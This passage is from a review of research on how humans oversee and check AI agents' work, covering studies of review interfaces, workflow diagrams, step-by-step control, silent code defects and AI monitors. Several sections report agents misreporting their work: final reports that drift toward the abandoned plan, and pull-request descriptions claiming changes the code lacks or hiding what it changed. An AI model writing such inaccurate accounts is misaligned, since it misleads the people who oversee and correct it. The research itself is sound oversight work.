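Participants ranked the list first overall, narrowly ahead of the cited text, and the full Magentic-UI display last. But when the researchers asked eight of them which would best help them validate an answer, the full display came first. They seem to have disliked reading the whole record but still considered it the safest thing to read.

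### How a reasonable process persuades

Six of the 12 participants explained accepting a wrong output by saying that the agent had gone about the task in a reasonable way. One wrote that the agent's steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Five participants gave the same kind of reason for accepting outputs that were right, which suggests that a reasonable-looking process does not help reviewers much in telling right outputs from wrong ones.

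The aquarium tickets show how this could happen. A sensible plan is to look up the daily prices, multiply by four visits, look up the price of the passes and subtract. An agent that guesses the youth price follows the same plan as one that reads it off the website. A summary that describes only the plan therefore omits the one detail that distinguishes the bad run from the good one. The reviewer becomes less suspicious of both runs. In the terms used earlier, her criterion rises but her sensitivity does not change.

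A process summary can still expose a missing step. One participant rejected the list of Yellowstone hikes, which had to be recommended by people with children, because the agent had never read the reviews to check whether the reviewers had children. Another thought the flowchart could reveal an error only if a step rested on a wrong overall assumption. This is a fair description of the flowchart's limits, since a box labelled "find youth price" looks the same whether or not the agent carries out the step correctly.

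Supporting evidence could persuade people in much the same way. One participant accepted a wrong result because the screenshots contained the information the participant would have relied on. Others thought they had checked thoroughly but had not opened every screenshot attached to a claim.

These are people's own explanations of their verdicts and may partly be rationalisations. The flowchart's low score fits the explanation, but the unbalanced tasks alone could have produced that score. It was also just one hand-made flowchart, and more elaborate workflow graphs might do better.

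Summaries that agents write about themselves could make the problem worse. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of their actions, drawing on a collection of 5,851 real sessions. A report referred to only about one action in eleven, which is not necessarily a fault, since a summary has to leave things out. On average, the reports were no closer to the agent's original plan than to its actions, but they leaned further towards the plan the more the agent had departed from it. A reviewer who used such a report to check that the agent had followed a sensible plan would be most misled in the runs where it had not. This result comes from the 2,327 sessions that had a plan, a log and a report, and all of them involved coding, so it may not hold for web agents.

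### What a list of assumptions adds

A history of steps records what the agent did, but many of the agent's errors are omissions. If the agent leaves a residency box unticked, there is no action to record, so a complete and accurate history may never mention residency. An entry such as "assumes the family does not live in Washington" makes the omission visible, and the user can check it immediately because she knows where the family lives and the agent does not.

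The agent's choice here depended more on the website than on the family. When Magentic-UI priced tickets for the Seattle Children's Museum, it consistently assumed that the user did live in Washington. The museum lists all its prices on one page, whereas the aquarium's website requires the extra tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that the benchmark they took their tasks from also defaults to the easiest path, so an agent can do well on it and still give many families the wrong total.

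A list of requirements can also show what information the agent failed to find. In one of the gym tasks, the agent had to find gyms within 200 metres of Tompkins Square Park with classes before 7 a.m. It answered that there were none, but there were three. A history of this run would contain searches and page visits, which can look thorough whether or not they turned anything up. A list can distinguish a gym that definitely has no early class from one whose timetable the agent never found. One participant preferred the list for this reason, saying that the other designs conveyed "confidence in the result when there really wasn't any".

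Participants also wanted to know about sources the agent had not consulted. One objected that citations push reviewers to retrace the agent's steps, so they can confirm each page it visited without learning that a better page existed. This resembles the anchoring problem, except that the agent's choice of evidence, rather than its conclusion, anchors the reviewer.

Somebody has to notice an assumption before it can go on the list. People wrote the lists in these studies. An agent that wrote its own list could easily leave out an assumption like the one behind the one-frame shift in the fly laboratory. Two participants in the later controlled study worried that a short list of assumptions meant that details were missing.

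### The controlled study

For the final study, the researchers built the list into Magentic-UI's trace and tested this interface on 12 new participants. Each person judged four outputs with the ordinary display and four with the new interface, and two outputs in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the displays and which tasks went with each. This removes the main flaw of the earlier comparison.

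The ordinary display included the agent's text, its screenshots and a final summary. The new interface also listed requirements and assumptions, highlighted the relevant parts of the trace, and linked each item to its evidence and to the original website. A green tick meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark that it had not established the answer, and a red cross that the evidence contradicted the requirement. The new interface also included a short summary with citations, which most participants ignored. Participants had about five minutes per output, judged it correct or incorrect, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

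Reviewers gave the correct verdict on 72.9% of outputs with the ordinary display (35 of 48) and 77.1% with the new interface (37 of 48). Accepting every output would have scored 50%, so reviewing helped with either display. When reviewers correctly rejected a wrong output, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface, compared with 271 with the ordinary display. Across all outputs, the average saving was only about 12 seconds.

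The small gain in accuracy is less encouraging when broken down into hits and false alarms. The counts of each can be calculated from the averages the paper reports for each kind of verdict. With 12 participants and two wrong outputs each, there were 24 wrong and 24 right outputs per display.

The paper gives no average time or confidence for right outputs that participants rejected with the new interface, which means they rejected none. They therefore accepted all 24 right outputs, and the other 13 of their 37 correct verdicts must have been rejections of wrong outputs.

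For the ordinary display, let f be the number of right outputs that participants rejected. They accepted 24 − f right outputs, so of their 35 correct verdicts, 11 + f were wrong outputs that they caught. They missed the remaining 13 − f. The average confidence for each kind of verdict, weighted by these counts, has to equal the overall average of 4.17:

[3.54 × (11 + f) + 3.64 × (13 − f) + 1.50 × f + 5.05 × (24 − f)] ÷ 48 = 4.17

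The solution is f = 2. With one false alarm the overall average would be 4.25, and with three it would be 4.09. The counts for f = 2 also reproduce the reported average time of 232.87 seconds, which is an independent check.

| Verdict | Ordinary display: number | Confidence | Seconds | New interface: number | Confidence | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output rejected | 13 | 3.54 | 271 | 13 | 4.23 | 230 |
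| Wrong output accepted | 11 | 3.64 | 252 | 11 | 4.82 | 234 |
| Right output rejected | 2 | 1.50 | 151 | 0 | – | – |
| Right output accepted | 22 | 5.05 | 208 | 24 | 4.71 | 211 |
| All | 48 | 4.17 | 233 | 48 | 4.60 | 221 |

Participants caught 13 of 24 wrong outputs (54%) with each display, so the whole gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms. Those two verdicts were close to guesses, with an average confidence of 1.5. Two false alarms placed at random among the 48 correct outputs would both fall under the same display about half the time.

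Confidence changed more than accuracy did. When participants accepted a wrong output, their confidence on the study's scale averaged 3.64 (between "somewhat" and "moderately" confident) with the ordinary display and 4.82 (nearly "quite confident") with the new interface.

With the ordinary display, participants were 1.4 points more confident when they accepted a right output than when they accepted a wrong one, but with the new interface they were slightly more confident about the wrong ones. The confidence ratings would therefore have helped an organisation choose which approvals to send for a second opinion if reviewers had used the ordinary display, but not if they had used the new interface. Something similar may happen in code review, where one participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) thought all three tasks had gone well but had failed one.

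### How far to trust the result

A study with 24 wrong outputs per display cannot show that the new interface leaves the hit rate unchanged. By a rough calculation that treats every verdict as independent, the true difference could be as large as 28 percentage points in either direction. The paper reports its results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, corrected for small samples. For accuracy, g was 0.18 (95% interval −0.52 to 0.94). For the time taken to catch an error, it was −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12), so it is uncertain even whether people found errors faster. The rise in confidence about wrongly accepted outputs had a g of 0.85, but its interval began at 0.01. The two sets of 11 verdicts also came from different mixes of people and tasks.

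The researchers wrote the requirements, assumptions and highlights by hand and deliberately followed the agent's own account. If the agent's trace wrongly indicated that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick. The researchers suspect that these ticks contributed to the excess confidence. The study is therefore a reasonable test of summaries based on an agent's own account, but a harsh test of checklists in general. A separate program that checked each requirement against the website might produce more useful ticks, much as a record of observed effects helped Wu and colleagues' approving model. However, hand-written lists are probably clearer than lists generated by software.

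Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves. This may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays, because someone who has worked out the answer has little need of a summary. Several participants said they would not make this effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake. It is unclear how less effort would change the result, because reviewers in a hurry might gain more from a good list or might just look for green ticks.

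The study probably understates the value of assumptions. Participants were judging someone else's question against a fixed answer, so they couldn't check "assumes the family lives in Washington" against their own lives. Several said that assumptions would be more useful in daily work. The list was also subject to the reasonable-process effect. One participant decided that an output was correct because the planning steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense, but a requirement can make sense even if the agent hasn't met it.

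### A similar result with live web pages

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) tested a different aid on 14 participants recruited through a university. The system uses a language model to find the web pages the agent based its answer on, then opens them live with the agent's searches and filters in place and the relevant parts highlighted. The comparison display gave the agent's answer and links to its sources, and both displays included the step-by-step trace. Each participant reviewed eight outputs, half of them wrong, and had to submit the right answer for each, so rejecting a wrong output was not enough.

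The results resemble those of the Magentic-UI study. Participants who reached the right answer took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds without it. With HANSEL, average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 on a 7-point scale. Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 82.1%, but the difference was not statistically significant. On wrong outputs, accuracy rose from 60.7% (17 of 28) to 67.9% (19 of 28).

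When these are added to the Magentic-UI counts, people handled 30 of 52 wrong outputs correctly with the simpler displays and 32 of 52 with the new ones. The sum is crude because HANSEL's participants had to correct an error, not just reject it. Still, if either aid had greatly helped people catch errors, we would expect a difference of more than two outputs.

HANSEL's evidence is live web pages, which should be harder to distort than an agent's description of them. But some participants checked only that the agent had taken the actions they expected, not whether those actions were correct. In a separate test on 96 tasks, the system found only 86% of the pages that human annotators had marked as evidence.

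Recordings of the successful reviews suggest that HANSEL saved time partly because participants didn't start by redoing the task. Without HANSEL, they began about a quarter of these reviews by going straight to their own browser and redoing it. With HANSEL, they never began that way, and nearly always opened one of the selected pages first. Redoing the task is slow, but it can lead the reviewer to a page the agent should have visited but didn't.

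## Workflow diagrams and step-by-step control: Trace2Flow and Pista

Neither the list of requirements nor HANSEL's live pages did much to help people catch wrong outputs. Two other systems from 2026 have better reported results. Trace2Flow draws a finished run as a diagram of how data passed from step to step. Pista pauses a spreadsheet agent after each important change so that the user can correct it. Trace2Flow's designers want to improve the record that people review afterwards, while Pista's designers think that reviewing afterwards is the problem.

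### How Trace2Flow builds its diagram

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the Wu of *Shall We Approve?*) takes the idea for Trace2Flow from workflow-automation tools such as n8n, in which the user draws a diagram of connected boxes and the software follows it. Each box is an operation, such as reading a file, and each line carries the output of one box into another. With Trace2Flow, the agent first does the task from an ordinary written request, and the software then reconstructs a diagram from the trace.

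The conversion has three stages. The software matches the tool calls in the trace to a catalogue of known operations and keeps an example of what each call returned. A language model then reads the user's request, the trace and the matched operations, and writes a compact description that gives the source of every input. For example, if a step uses the files that an earlier step listed, its input is `list_1.files`. Finally, a compiler turns each reference into a line on the diagram and checks that the source exists and fits the input. If a check fails, the model gets one more attempt. The user can open any box to see its inputs and outputs, change its settings and run it again.

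The diagram's main addition to a list of steps is its lines. A list can record that the agent read a file, but the lines also show where the contents went next, if anywhere.

The second stage is the weak point because the model reads the request as well as the trace, so it could draw the connection the user asked for instead of the one the agent made. The researchers refined Trace2Flow on the same tasks they used in their study, so the study doesn't show how people would do with a faulty diagram.

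### What participants caught

The 20 participants used AI agents at least weekly. The researchers replayed a recorded run in each session, so everyone given the same task saw the same mistake. In 23 sessions, the participant had a chat display with the request, a checklist of the agent's progress and the final output. In the other 23, the participant could also open the diagram. Each participant worked both with and without the diagram, on different tasks.

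Participants understood the run better with the diagram. On average they named 94% of the agent's main steps, compared with 78% without it, and 84% of its tools, compared with 66%. They correctly answered 82% of questions about how the agent had done the work, compared with 57%. They were also better at judging whether the agent had completed the task.

| Task | What went wrong | Chat only | With diagram |
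|---|---|---|---|
| Screen CVs | The agent accepted a fictional place as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sort news articles | The request swapped the destinations of relevant and irrelevant articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| List books | The request left out the sheet for non-fiction | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Add customer reviews | The agent did not filter out reviews already recorded | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| All | | 7 of 23 (30%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

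This is a far bigger gain than in the Magentic-UI or HANSEL studies, although its size is very uncertain. The paper's statistical model estimates that the odds of a correct verdict were about 14 times higher with the diagram, but the standard error implies a 95% interval from roughly 2 to 100 times.

Every run in the study contained an error, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored 100%. Without correct runs, the study could not measure false alarms, and the diagram could have raised the score partly by making people more suspicious. Suspicion probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because 70% of the participants who identified the errors in the news and book tasks said the diagram had helped them notice.

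Those two errors were also in the request. The agent followed the prompt, but the prompt did not match the workplace scenario participants had read. Participants could have found both errors by rereading the prompt. On these tasks, correct verdicts rose from 5 of 12 to 10 of 11. On the two tasks where the agent itself made the error, they rose from 2 of 11 to 5 of 12, which is encouraging but rests on very few sessions.

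### A fictional place and some unused reviews

In the CV task, the agent had to screen three candidates for a developer job that required them to be based in Europe. One CV gave a fictional location, which the agent treated as European. The diagram of this run has the same boxes and lines as a correct run's diagram, because the mistake is in a judgement made inside a box. Participants who open that box can see the CV and the verdict, but they still have to think to question whether the place exists. One participant saw three CVs and three entries in the final sheet, one of them marked "fit", and assumed that the agent had succeeded. The participant compared this assumption to trusting the summary on a bank statement without checking each entry.

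In the review task, the agent had to compare customer reviews with those already in a spreadsheet and add only the missing ones. It read the existing reviews but didn't use them, and added every review. A list of steps would make this look correct, because a careful agent would also start by reading the existing reviews. The diagram shows no connection between the existing reviews and the choice of what to add. Nobody caught the error with the chat display, and only two of six participants caught it with the diagram.

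A missing line is evidently easy to overlook, and the review task had no pattern to make the omission stand out. Something was also missing in the book task, but the diagram had one branch for the first sheet and one for the second, which made the gap conspicuous. One participant said, "There should be a third branch."

These diagrams therefore seem best at exposing data that went to the wrong place or nowhere, and they help little when the agent misjudges the content. That may be why a flowchart scored worst on wrong outputs among the three summaries that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared.

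### Comparing one source with another

Wu and colleagues also coded the screen recordings to see how participants reached their verdicts. Cross-checking meant comparing one source with another, such as the prompt with the output, or the result of a rerun box with the final answer. The table shows how many sessions of each kind ended in a correct verdict.

| What the participant did | Chat only | With diagram |
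|---|---|---|
| No recognisable pattern | 0 of 3 | – |
| Checked only the output | 1 of 10 | – |
| Checked only the diagram | – | 0 of 2 |
| Checked both, without comparing them | – | 4 of 8 |
| Cross-checked | 6 of 10 | 11 of 13 |

Participants reached the correct verdict in 17 of the 23 sessions with cross-checking and in 5 of the 23 without it, a larger gap than the one between the two displays.

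But the diagram made cross-checking only slightly more common, in 13 sessions with it compared with 10 without. If that had been its only effect, about nine of the 23 diagram sessions would have ended in a correct verdict, rather than the actual 15. Most of the gain came from participants reaching correct verdicts more often within each kind of checking, presumably because the diagram gave them more to find.

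Nobody told participants to cross-check, so the study cannot show that cross-checking caused the success. Careful people may cross-check more and also catch more errors in other ways, and someone who already suspects a mistake will naturally compare sources to confirm it. A fairly cheap experiment could settle this by instructing half the reviewers to cross-check.

### Pista: correcting the agent while it works

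In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) built Pista, an add-in for Microsoft Excel. Before the agent starts, the user sees its planned actions and an editable list of decisions they may care about, such as how to handle missing values. The agent pauses each time it changes data or a formula, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause, Pista shows an explanation, the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills. If one lookup formula fills 500 cells, the user can check the formula instead of 500 values.

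She can also ask a question or correct that one step. If the correction affects later steps, the agent redoes them on a new branch and keeps the old version for comparison.

Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, each did one spreadsheet task with Pista and one with a stripped-down version of the same agent, which changed the spreadsheet and then wrote a summary. Each task had five requirements and was designed to fit into 15 minutes.

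| | Summary afterwards | Pista |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 50% | 53% |
| Issues detected per session | 1.75 | 2.12 |
| Relevant points when explaining what the agent did | 2.94 | 4.38 |
| Average length of a prompt | 27.6 words | 12.9 words |

The difference in issues detected is 34 to 28 across all sessions. The paper reports no significance test, and the counts combine issues detected by users with issues detected by the tool. The researchers did not plant errors, so the total number of issues to find is unknown. The agent may have made more mistakes in one condition, and a user who sees every intermediate step has more to object to.

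The finished spreadsheets were hardly better with Pista, meeting about half of the requirements in both conditions. The stronger result was that people could explain more of what the agent had done (p = 0.015). They also rated Pista as easier to follow and control, though the Trace2Flow and Pista teams were both testing their own tools, and participants could probably tell which version was new.

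Participants trusted Pista more, and one said they therefore "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking. Sabouri and colleagues argue that watching the work helps people trust it to the right degree. To show that, they would have needed to find higher trust when the agent was right than when it was wrong. Overreliance could also explain a general rise in trust when the results barely improved.

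### Does oversight require taking part?

Sabouri and colleagues conclude from these results that meaningful oversight of agents "requires not improved post-hoc review mechanisms, but active participation in decisions". The experiment cannot support this, because no participant had an improved way to review the work afterwards. Pista's users saw more about each step while they could still change the outcome. Separating the effect of the extra information from the effect of its timing would require a third group that received the same formulas and explanations after the run ended.

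Trace2Flow comes close to supplying that group, although with different tasks and people. Its participants took no part in the run, and giving them a workflow diagram roughly doubled the share of errors they caught. The word "requires" is therefore too strong. But participants with the diagram still missed 8 of 23 errors, and even with a diagram, reviewing afterwards can't prevent errors from taking effect during the run. In the news task, the agent had posted the wrong summaries to Slack before anyone reviewed its work.

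Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested timing more cleanly in *When Should Users Check?* by keeping the display the same and varying only when people checked. Their 48 participants supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. In one condition participants checked only at the end, and in the other the agent also paused along the way for checks. A model placed the pauses to minimise the expected total time, given the chance of an error at each step and the time needed to check, diagnose and redo work.

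The shopping task, which had eight steps of 20 seconds each, shows why pausing can save time. If the agent makes a mistake in step 2 and the user finds it at the end, the agent redoes seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. If the user finds it at a pause after step 3, the agent redoes two steps, which takes 40 seconds. A mistake in the last step takes 20 seconds to fix either way, so the earlier pauses save no time.

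The results followed this pattern. Pauses cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds. They saved about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. This is good evidence that checking during a run can save time, but the study didn't measure what share of errors people missed.

Taking part also does not guarantee good judgement. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with agents on six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. Taking part in planning and execution helped people fix faulty plans and mistakes, but it did not help them judge whether to trust the result. It also took considerable mental effort, and in some tasks users made the plan worse. He and colleagues suspect that plausible plans misled people into trusting agents that were wrong.

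### More facts, or the same facts better arranged

The comparison groups in the Trace2Flow and Pista studies had less information and a less helpful layout. In the Trace2Flow study, people using the chat display could not open a step to see what the agent had read and produced. Pista's comparison group could click on cells to see formulas, but had no explanation of each step. So neither study shows whether reviewers need a better layout or just more information.

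*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, the experiment with four approval screens, addresses this directly. In a typical case, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asks to send a file it built from the raw invoices. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so only the history reveals the problem. The d′ and c values below are calculated from the published counts.

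| Screen | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16.3 s |
| Exact details added | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23.4 s |
| User's policy and full log added | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33.2 s |

Reviewers who saw more facts were somewhat better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. They were also more willing to refuse requests, whereas the summary in the invented example at the start made reviewers less willing. Seeing the user's restriction next to the request may explain some of this. These results are some of the better evidence so far that context can improve human review, but only 20 people saw each screen, and half of the requests were unsafe, a far higher share than a reviewer would see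 at work.

Reviewers refused 37 more unsafe requests with the last screen than with the first. Adding information accounted for 27 of these, and rearranging it accounted for 10. After adjustment, rearranging the information reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. The new layout did not help with violations that depended on several intermediate steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 with either layout. The unused reviews in Trace2Flow were a similar problem, and most people missed them.

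### What each method costs the user

The Trace2Flow paper does not report how long people spent reviewing. On a related follow-up task, people took 6 minutes 12 seconds when editing the diagram and 5 minutes 24 seconds when editing the old prompt, a difference that was not statistically significant. The original tasks were small, and the longest path in each reference workflow had five to ten steps. A diagram of a run with hundreds of steps could be about as hard to read as the trace.

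Pista requires the user to stay while the agent works, or the agent waits for her. The study reports no completion times, so it is unclear how much time this adds. Among the practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 30.8% reviewed an agent's changes step by step. One interviewee said that following an agent too closely turned a person from a user of AI into "more of a maintainer of AI". *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers also guide agents beforehand, by giving them instructions and limits or by drafting a plan with them. According to Wu and colleagues, the same study found that developers did little monitoring during a run and relied more on reviewing the work afterwards.

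## Checking a coding agent's work when nothing looks wrong

A developer who waits until the agent has finished to review its work will probably start by running the code and its tests. This catches errors that make a program crash or return nothing, but not silent defects, which pass the visible checks and give no outward sign. *Looks Fine to Me* measured how often people find silent defects when they have the full requirements, the code, a place to test it and an agent that answers questions.

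Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each did six short programming tasks, and in each task a coding agent wrote one function. For each participant, two functions were correct, two had a silent defect, and two visibly failed the checks, with a comment explaining why. The researchers balanced the order of these conditions across participants. Participants couldn't submit a function until the checks passed, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

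Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the study has an outcome (39%).

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Joined back-to-back classes together | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| Build class rosters | Left members out of every class after their first | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
| Report machine status | Kept a machine's first reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
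| Order a waiting list | Kept the request listed first, not the earliest one | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Total members' charges | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

Participants' confidence changed little from task to task, even though their success varied widely. When they missed a defect and rated their confidence, they gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. In the first half of the session, confidence averaged 4.30 for defects they fixed and 4.12 for defects they missed, so it was a poor guide to whether a defect remained.

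Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect and testing the repair, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have caught the missed defects.

The paper does not report how often participants "corrected" code that was already right. Without that false alarm rate, readers cannot calculate d′ or tell how much of the difference between tasks reflects suspicion.

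### From the requirement to the missed refund

In the billing task, the agent had to turn a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations into a total for each member. An approved charge adds to the total, a refund reduces it, and a cancelled charge has no effect. The agent's code treated refunds as cancellations, so it ignored them. For a hypothetical member who paid $40 and got it all back, the code would return $40 instead of zero.

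The participant now has a brief that covers refunds, code that handles them in some way, and passing checks. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the defect. Asking the agent to check its work lets the system that made the mistake choose what to check. Even a sensible test with a cancelled charge would pass, because the code handles cancellations correctly. To find the defect, the participant has to test a refund or read the line that handles it.

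Three of the 12 participants missed even the easiest of the six defects. In the class-times task, the defect was a `<=` that should have been a `<`. To catch it, a participant had to think of a class that ends exactly when the next one starts in the same room, and only one of the 12 fixed it.

A reviewer can therefore have the context without using it. The brief describes what correct code does, but the reviewer still has to turn a requirement into a test that a plausible mistake would fail. One participant noticed that "the supplied example did not test case-insensitive behavior", tried it, and saw the code fail. Another "mostly copied the instructions and asked it to handle edge cases", giving the context back to the agent but not using it to check anything.

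### Where the reviews stopped

The researchers used messages, test code and interface logs to trace how far each review got. The 43 misses break down as follows.

| How far the review got | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a generic way, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
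| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In 29 of the 43 misses, the participant never tested anything specific to the task. Participants recognised the defect in 30 of the 35 reviews that produced evidence of it. The main difficulty was deciding what to test, so the most useful context might be a short statement of what the existing checks leave out, such as "no test includes a refund". The researchers suggest highlighting untested requirements but did not try it.

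Every participant had the brief, so the study can't show how much it helped. People without it might have fixed far fewer than 28 defects. The study does show that complete and accurate requirements were not enough for most of these reviews. Skill mattered too. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

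After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 afterwards. They checked about as often in both halves, going beyond the required checks in about 91% of reviews, but they recognised 54% of the defects in the second half, compared with 31% in the first. Some of this improvement is probably due to practice, and some may not carry over to ordinary work. One participant said the feedback had suggested "a trap in the questions".

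### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.046) and held after adjusting for task difficulty. The researchers suggest that a failure briefly makes people more careful and that a single success can undo the effect.

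The evidence is still thin, because the 11 cases came from only six people. The 9% is also suspiciously low. Participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before that round's visible failure, so if the effect had simply worn off, we would expect a similar rate here. Perhaps a correct answer after a failure leaves people more trusting than they were at the start, but six unlucky or inattentive people could produce the same number. The paper also reports a 40% success rate for all silent defects after a visible failure, which is 14 of 35, but the two groups add up to only 13 successes. If the missing success belongs to the delayed group, 9% becomes 18%.

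If the effect is real, planting one known error a month, along the lines that Mitchell and colleagues propose, would not keep reviewers alert.

### Can an AI monitor find what the agent left out?

The researchers wrote the brief in that experiment, so it was complete and true. An agent's own account may be incomplete or false. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues relied on people to list the agent's assumptions. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could find this kind of information themselves.

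Their benchmark has three parts, each with 100 cases. For the first, they deleted 484 requirements from detailed specifications of software projects and left the code unchanged. The model had to find rules that the code followed but the document no longer mentioned. One example is a rule for scoring unanswered questions, which can reverse the ranking of the models being compared.

The second part changes the code but not the specification. Each project contains five silent substitutions, which contradict the specification but pass all existing tests. For example, a program that should count only exact matches might also count answers with a similar meaning. These substitutions are similar to the ignored refund.

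For the third part, the researchers took real sessions in which a user objected to something a coding agent did, and cut each record just before the objection. The model had to identify the decision the user should have had a chance to confirm.

Sun and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. On omitted requirements, their F1 scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.49. F1 combines the share of omissions found with the share of findings that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Scores for explaining the silent substitutions ranged from 0.13 to 0.69. In the real sessions, the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of cases. The researchers ran every model with reasoning off or set to low, so these figures probably understate what the models can do.

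Most scores improved when a program first organised the record. For a session, it grouped each user request with the agent's actions and reply. For code, it grouped each result with the conditions and operations that led to it. The program did this without a language model, so it could not invent explanations, but it could still repeat the agent's false statements.

Every case in the main test contained a problem for the models to find. Sun and colleagues therefore also gave three models a mix of 50 sessions with a decision worth checking and 50 without. The d′ values below are calculated from their results.

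| Model | Record | Flagged when warranted | Flagged when not warranted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Raw | 90% | 88% | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Organised | 94% | 84% | 0.56 |
| Kimi K3 | Raw | 50% | 40% | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | Organised | 58% | 30% | 0.73 |
| GLM-5.3 | Raw | 46% | 36% | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 | Organised | 54% | 16% | 1.09 |

With the raw record, all three models performed close to chance. Organising the same events improved sensitivity in each case, which suggests that arrangement matters as well as content. But GPT-5.6 Luna still flagged 84% of the sessions that needed no attention, and a user who received that many warnings would soon stop reading them.

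The coding agent Codex did five research tasks, once with a review tool based on this method and once without. This is the closest evidence on review quality, because nobody gave the models' findings to human reviewers and counted the errors they caught. In one task, Codex had to choose a setting for a classifier. The plan mentioned both accuracy and recall (the share of true cases found) but did not say which mattered more. One setting gave 70% accuracy and 100% recall, and the other gave 80% accuracy and 33% recall. Without the tool, Codex chose the more accurate setting without asking the user. With the tool, it asked, and the user chose the same setting. The question was still worth asking, because a user screening for a dangerous disease would probably have chosen the setting with higher recall.

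### Pull-request descriptions that don't match the code

A pull request's description is a natural place for a reviewer to start. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents and found a serious mismatch between description and code in 406 of them (1.7%). The rate was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot and below 1% for Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Devin.

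They also classified 432 descriptions that people had judged partly or wholly inaccurate. The most common problem (45.4%) was "phantom changes", their term for descriptions that claim work the code does not contain. Another 22.0% understated the scope of the change. Understatement may be the more dangerous error, because a reviewer can check the code for a change the description claims, but she has no prompt to look for one it omits.

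The 1.7% covers only gross mismatches. Gong and colleagues' score compares the length of the description with the amount of code changed, and checks whether the kinds of file it mentions were edited and whether its language suits the type of task. A description that read "subtracts refunds from each member's total" could pass all three tests even if the code ignored refunds. In a check against human judgements, the score found 55% of the misaligned descriptions, and 26% of the descriptions it flagged were not misaligned.

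Projects accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with a flagged description and 80.0% of the others. This gap could mean that reviewers noticed the false claims, or that some of the flagged pull requests were unfinished, which projects would reject whatever the description said. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty changes and for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress), which suggests that some were unfinished. Projects still merged 115 of the flagged pull requests, and the study does not show whether anyone had noticed the mismatch.

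*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents describe individual commits (the saved steps within a pull request) better than people do, but people summarise the whole pull request better. It measured this largely by similarity of wording, which doesn't show whether a description is accurate. Still, a reviewer most needs the overall summary at the start.

One way to rely less on the agent's account of its work is to have the code described independently. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026) describe ARCTIC, a system they built at Meta, in *From Code Review to Code Critique*. One model uses the conversation, the plan and linked documents, but not the code, to work out why the developer wanted the change. A second, given neither the conversation nor the agent's summary, describes what the code does. A third compares the two accounts and gives the difference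 a "drift" score from 0 to 100.

This separation should expose both phantom changes and unrequested ones. In a test on 118 changes, the drift scores agreed closely with human annotators' scores. But the first account includes the agent's messages as well as the developer's, so it is not fully independent. A description in ordinary language may also be too coarse to reveal silent defects. For example, "Merges overlapping classes" is a fair summary of the class-times function whether it uses `<=` or `<`.

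### Starting from an automated review

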